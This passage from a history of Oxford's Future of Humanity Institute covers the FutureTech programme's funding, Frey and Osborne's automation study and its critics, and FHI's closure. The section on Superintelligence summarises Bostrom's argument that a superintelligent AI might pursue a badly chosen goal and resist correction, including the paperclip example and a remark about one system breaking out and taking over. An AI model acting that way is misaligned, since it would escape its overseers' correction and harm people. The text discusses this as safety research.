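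Sandberg accepts that FHI did a fair amount of research to satisfy grants, but he maintains that it also did much significant work. He was one of the researchers, so he is hardly a neutral judge, but some outside evidence supports his view. According to Timelines Wiki, FHI's most cited article by 2011 was Bostrom and Sandberg's survey of cognitive enhancement, which the EU had paid FHI to study. The survey was a success by ordinary academic standards, though FHI was by then leaving that field. *Anthropic Shadow*, which dealt directly with catastrophic risk, won its journal's prize for the best paper of the year, so a paper could be central to FHI's mission and also earn academic recognition.

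## The Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology and the end of the School's funding

As FHI wound down its work on enhancement, the School gave Bostrom a second programme to direct. According to the Oxford Martin School's *New integrative research to be developed on future technologies* (26 August 2010), the programme would begin with the long-term future of computing, rapid technological change and existential risks. Bostrom and Bill Roscoe, an Oxford computer scientist, were to lead it, with David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found quantum computing, as senior adviser. The School expected it to draw on FHI, Savulescu's BEP and the new Institute for the Future of Computing, which Roscoe co-directed.

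### Which of the School's money paid for it

The School approved the FutureTech programme about five months after Martin's matched pledge had closed, but the pledge does not appear to have paid for it. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Summer Newsletter 2010* (2010) marks 15 institutes and programmes as new and describes newly funded projects at four older institutes, which together make up all 19 matched projects. Roscoe's Institute for the Future of Computing is among them, but FutureTech is not. "Future Technologies" first appears a few months later, among the thirty groups in the Oxford Martin School's *Newsletter Winter 2010* (2010).

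The £225,000 that a private donor added to the programme can't have been a matched gift either, because matched gifts had to be at least $1 million each. The School therefore probably paid for FutureTech out of its general income, in which case the money most likely came from the 2005 endowment. This is an inference, since neither the School nor Sandberg names the fund.

### A programme inside FHI

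In practice, FutureTech's researchers worked at FHI. In February 2012, Sandberg forwarded a job advertisement, *New position with the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, to a transhumanist mailing list. It offered a "James Martin" fellowship within the programme, and its heading placed the post in the Faculty of Philosophy and in "The Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford Martin School". The contact address was a suite in Littlegate House, and Ó hÉigeartaigh used a Faculty email address. The advertisement named Bostrom as the director and did not mention Roscoe, who may have had a smaller part in the programme by then.

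The fellow was to study the social and strategic effects of new technologies, including machine intelligence, biosecurity and surveillance. Applicants could come from any discipline, and the job lasted one year full-time or two years part-time.

*New AI risks research institute at Oxford*, a post on LessWrong, called the programme "roughly a spin-off of FHI" that would concentrate on AI, nanotechnology and "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. One reader wondered whether to move a monthly donation from FHI to the programme, but the two shared so much that this would have made little difference.

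The programme's publications covered more than the post suggested. The Oxford Martin School lists a book on nanotechnology by the engineer Eric Drexler, papers on patents, and a study of why famous predictions about AI had gone wrong. It also lists Deutsch's work on "constructor theory", which tries to express the laws of physics as statements about which changes are possible and which are not. In May 2012 Deutsch joined Drexler and Bostrom at an FHI seminar on how to analyse the limits of technological progress.

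### Frey and Osborne's study of jobs

The programme's most widely cited study was by Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at the School, and Maike Osborne, a machine-learning researcher in Oxford's engineering department who published it as Michael Osborne. The programme and the engineering department had hosted a workshop on machines and employment, and Frey and Osborne used its discussions to judge what computers could and could not do.

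Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, worked in four steps:

1. They took descriptions of 702 occupations from O*NET, an American government database of the skills and tasks that each job involves.
2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, and a 0 if not. They chose the occupations they felt surest about.
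3. They described every occupation by nine O*NET ratings of things that machines found difficult. Three concerned dexterity and cramped workplaces, two concerned originality and the arts, and four concerned social skills such as persuasion and caring for others.
4. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on the 70 occupations. They then used it to estimate the probability that computers could take over each of the 702.

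The classifier gives each occupation a score, *f*, on the assumption that occupations with similar ratings should have similar scores. It turns the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so a score of 0 means a probability of 50% and a score of 2 means about 88%.

Frey and Osborne tested the method by training the classifier on half of the 70 occupations and comparing its answers with their own labels for the other half. They repeated this 100 times with different random halves. Given one occupation they had labelled automatable and one they had not, the classifier rated the first as more automatable about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but the test could not show that they were correct, because it checked the classifier only against the researchers' own judgement.

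Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was above 70%. Such occupations accounted for 47% of American employment in 2010, or about 65 million of the 138 million jobs in their data. They included most work in transport, offices and factories. Paralegals were at high risk and lawyers at low risk. Risk was generally greatest in jobs with low pay and few graduates.

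The 47% is the share of jobs in occupations that computers might become able to do, over an unspecified period of "perhaps a decade or two". It is not a forecast that nearly half of all jobs will disappear. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", because this also depends on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They also left out any new jobs that technology might create. Sandberg calls the figure widely misunderstood, though the paper's wording probably contributed to this. For example, Frey and Osborne write that most workers in transport and logistics "are likely to be substituted by computer capital", which sounds like a forecast.

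Other economists objected to treating whole occupations as automatable. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) pointed out that even high-risk occupations often include many tasks that are hard to automate, and that people with the same job title may do different tasks. After accounting for these differences, they found that 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. Their figure for the United States was also 9%, according to the labour blog OnLabor. At that rate, about 12 million of Frey and Osborne's 138 million jobs would be automatable, instead of 65 million.

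The two sides disagree about how automation happens. Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne replied that counting tasks is misleading because engineers often redesign the work instead of copying what the worker does. In their example, electric streetlights made the lamplighter's job easier, and then substations controlled the lights from a distance and few lamplighters were needed, though nobody had built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. A count of the tasks machines could do would have suggested that lamplighters were safe.

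The example shows that a task-based estimate can be too low, but it doesn't show that 47% was right. Frey and Osborne had tried to allow for redesigned work when they labelled the 70 occupations, and in 2013 they could only guess which redesigns would succeed.

They also revised some of their conclusions. In 2013 they had rated journalists, scientists and software engineers at low risk of automation because they expected computers to keep struggling with creative and social work. By 2023 they accepted that AI could do many social tasks that people do remotely, and creative tasks that recombine existing ideas. They still considered personal relationships, radically original work and physical work in unpredictable places hard to automate. They thought generative AI would mostly increase competition by helping less skilled writers and programmers, much as satellite navigation had let Uber drivers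 compete with taxi drivers who knew the streets.

Frey and Osborne also suspected that language models might already be close to their limits. Models have since improved far beyond GPT-4, the leading model at the time, so at least that part of their reassessment is out of date.

According to Sandberg, after FutureTech ended this research continued in the School's Programme on Technology and Employment, which later became the Programme on the Future of Work, with Frey as director.

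### *Superintelligence* and the turn to AI

The School counts Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as the programme's other main result, but he started it before the programme existed. Sandberg writes that Bostrom began a book about existential risk in 2009 and found that the chapter on AI was "getting out of hand". The dangers of superintelligent systems, especially ones that could improve themselves, were a much larger subject than he had expected, and the chapter became a research project and then the whole book.

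A superintelligence would be far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. Bostrom argued that such a system would not automatically share human values, and that people might be unable to correct it once it was running. In an example from his earlier work, somebody tells a powerful AI to improve the output of a paperclip factory. If the AI can also improve itself, it might turn the whole Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. It could do this harm without hating anyone, by pursuing a badly chosen goal very effectively.

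FHI turned to AI while he was writing:

- **January 2011:** FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first conference explicitly about AI. Bostrom's early manuscript circulated among the participants, and the speakers included Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind.
- **2011 and 2012:** FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and then Daniel Dewey as its first technical researchers on AI safety.
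- **December 2012:** Oxford hosted that year's conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks. FHI followed it with a conference of its own on the effects AGI might have.
- **September 2013:** FHI hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as the main speaker.

The School's money cannot have started FHI's shift towards AI. FHI's researchers had discussed the dangers of AI for years, and Bostrom had a manuscript to show people by January 2011, probably eight months before FutureTech's funding began. Sandberg says the change came about because AI looked more important the more the researchers studied it. Ough adds that machine learning was making progress again after a long slump, which gave everyone a reason to pay attention.

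Private money also paid for some of the new work. In January 2012 Sandberg forwarded an advertisement for a three-year fellowship on "Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI", named after the donor Alexander Tamas. Dewey very likely filled it. The post was in FutureTech, so a researcher in the School's programme did not necessarily depend on the School for a salary. FHI was separately recruiting for its own AI fellowship, from January to September 2012, according to ILLC's *Postdoctoral fellowship Foundations and future of AI*.

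The programme still helped a great deal. It almost certainly paid Bostrom's salary during the later years of writing *Superintelligence*, which took him several years to finish. It also brought the philosopher Vincent Müller to FHI, and Sandberg gives Müller much of the credit for the success of the AI conferences. Without the School's £1.2 million, Bostrom would probably still have written the book, but he might have taken longer and had fewer colleagues to discuss it with. The programme better explains how quickly FHI's AI research grew than why it began.

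The book was a bestseller, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. The School, which had helped to pay for it, calls it "the most rigorous analysis to date" of where AI might lead. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks at another institute, told Ough that the idea of one system breaking out and taking over now looks outdated, because AI seems to be developing as many separate systems. Ough also suggests that the book may have made some company leaders more aware of how powerful AGI could be. Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. The book's overall effect on safety is hard to judge if it also encouraged people to build the technology.

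### The donors who replaced the School

The School still described FHI as part of itself when its funding for the institute was ending. In December 2015 the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) called the School FHI's "parent organisation". The grant came from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, and was for a new AI research centre at Cambridge with FHI as one of the partners. Goldin said the School had been "an early supporter" of research into AI's long-term effects. His description was fair, but "parent" suggests more control than the School had by then, since the Faculty handled FHI's administration and other donors were taking over the costs.

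Neither Sandberg nor the School gives a specific reason why the School's funding stopped. Ending it fits the School's idea of itself as a "kickstarter" whose programmes should eventually find their own money. The School also says on its *About Us* page that the research it supports must be work that "could not have been undertaken without our support". If the School already applied this rule in 2015, FHI would have had trouble meeting it, because the success of *Superintelligence* had attracted much richer donors.

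The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, was one of the first. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that FHI would share the grant with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Musk and Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had supplied the money. The two centres planned to study the strategic consequences of AI that exceeded human abilities and, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, to look for policies to reduce the risks.

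Sandberg puts FHI's total from this round of grants at $1.8 million. He probably includes all of the shared grant, which was a little over $1.5 million, and two smaller awards to FHI researchers.

The European Research Council then gave €2 million for research on how to make decisions under extreme uncertainty. Bostrom's team wanted to find something better than the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid an action if it might cause serious harm. Open Philanthropy soon became the most important donor, giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Its two grants were almost six times the £2.5 million the School had provided, and FHI could spend them much more freely.

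FHI grew to about 40 staff before the pandemic. Its largest team became its new programme on AI governance, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI. But FHI left a large part of the £13.3 million unspent, because the Faculty had little capacity to handle new appointments and later stopped them.

### The closure, and the School's AI work today

The Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed the institute the following April. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", whose slow procedures did not suit an institute that wanted to move quickly. The university gave no detailed account. Its short statement said that it regularly reviewed how best to organise its research, had decided to close FHI after such a review, and recognised FHI's important contribution to the field. Bostrom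 told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of capacity to manage FHI. He also said that it had denied any connection with a racist email he wrote in 1996 and apologised for in January 2023, over which it had suspended him before clearing him of holding racist views. The university has not contradicted him. Some former staff think FHI was partly to blame. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who resigned in 2021, told Bostrom that he had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The university answered Ough's questions only with the same statement, and the Faculty's chair declined to comment, so FHI's side is much better documented.

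The School continues to support research on AI's effects on society. In 2026 its more than 30 programmes still include one on the future of work. Its website lists Frey and Osborne's 2023 reassessment and a more recent paper, *Agentic inequality*, about unequal access to AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.
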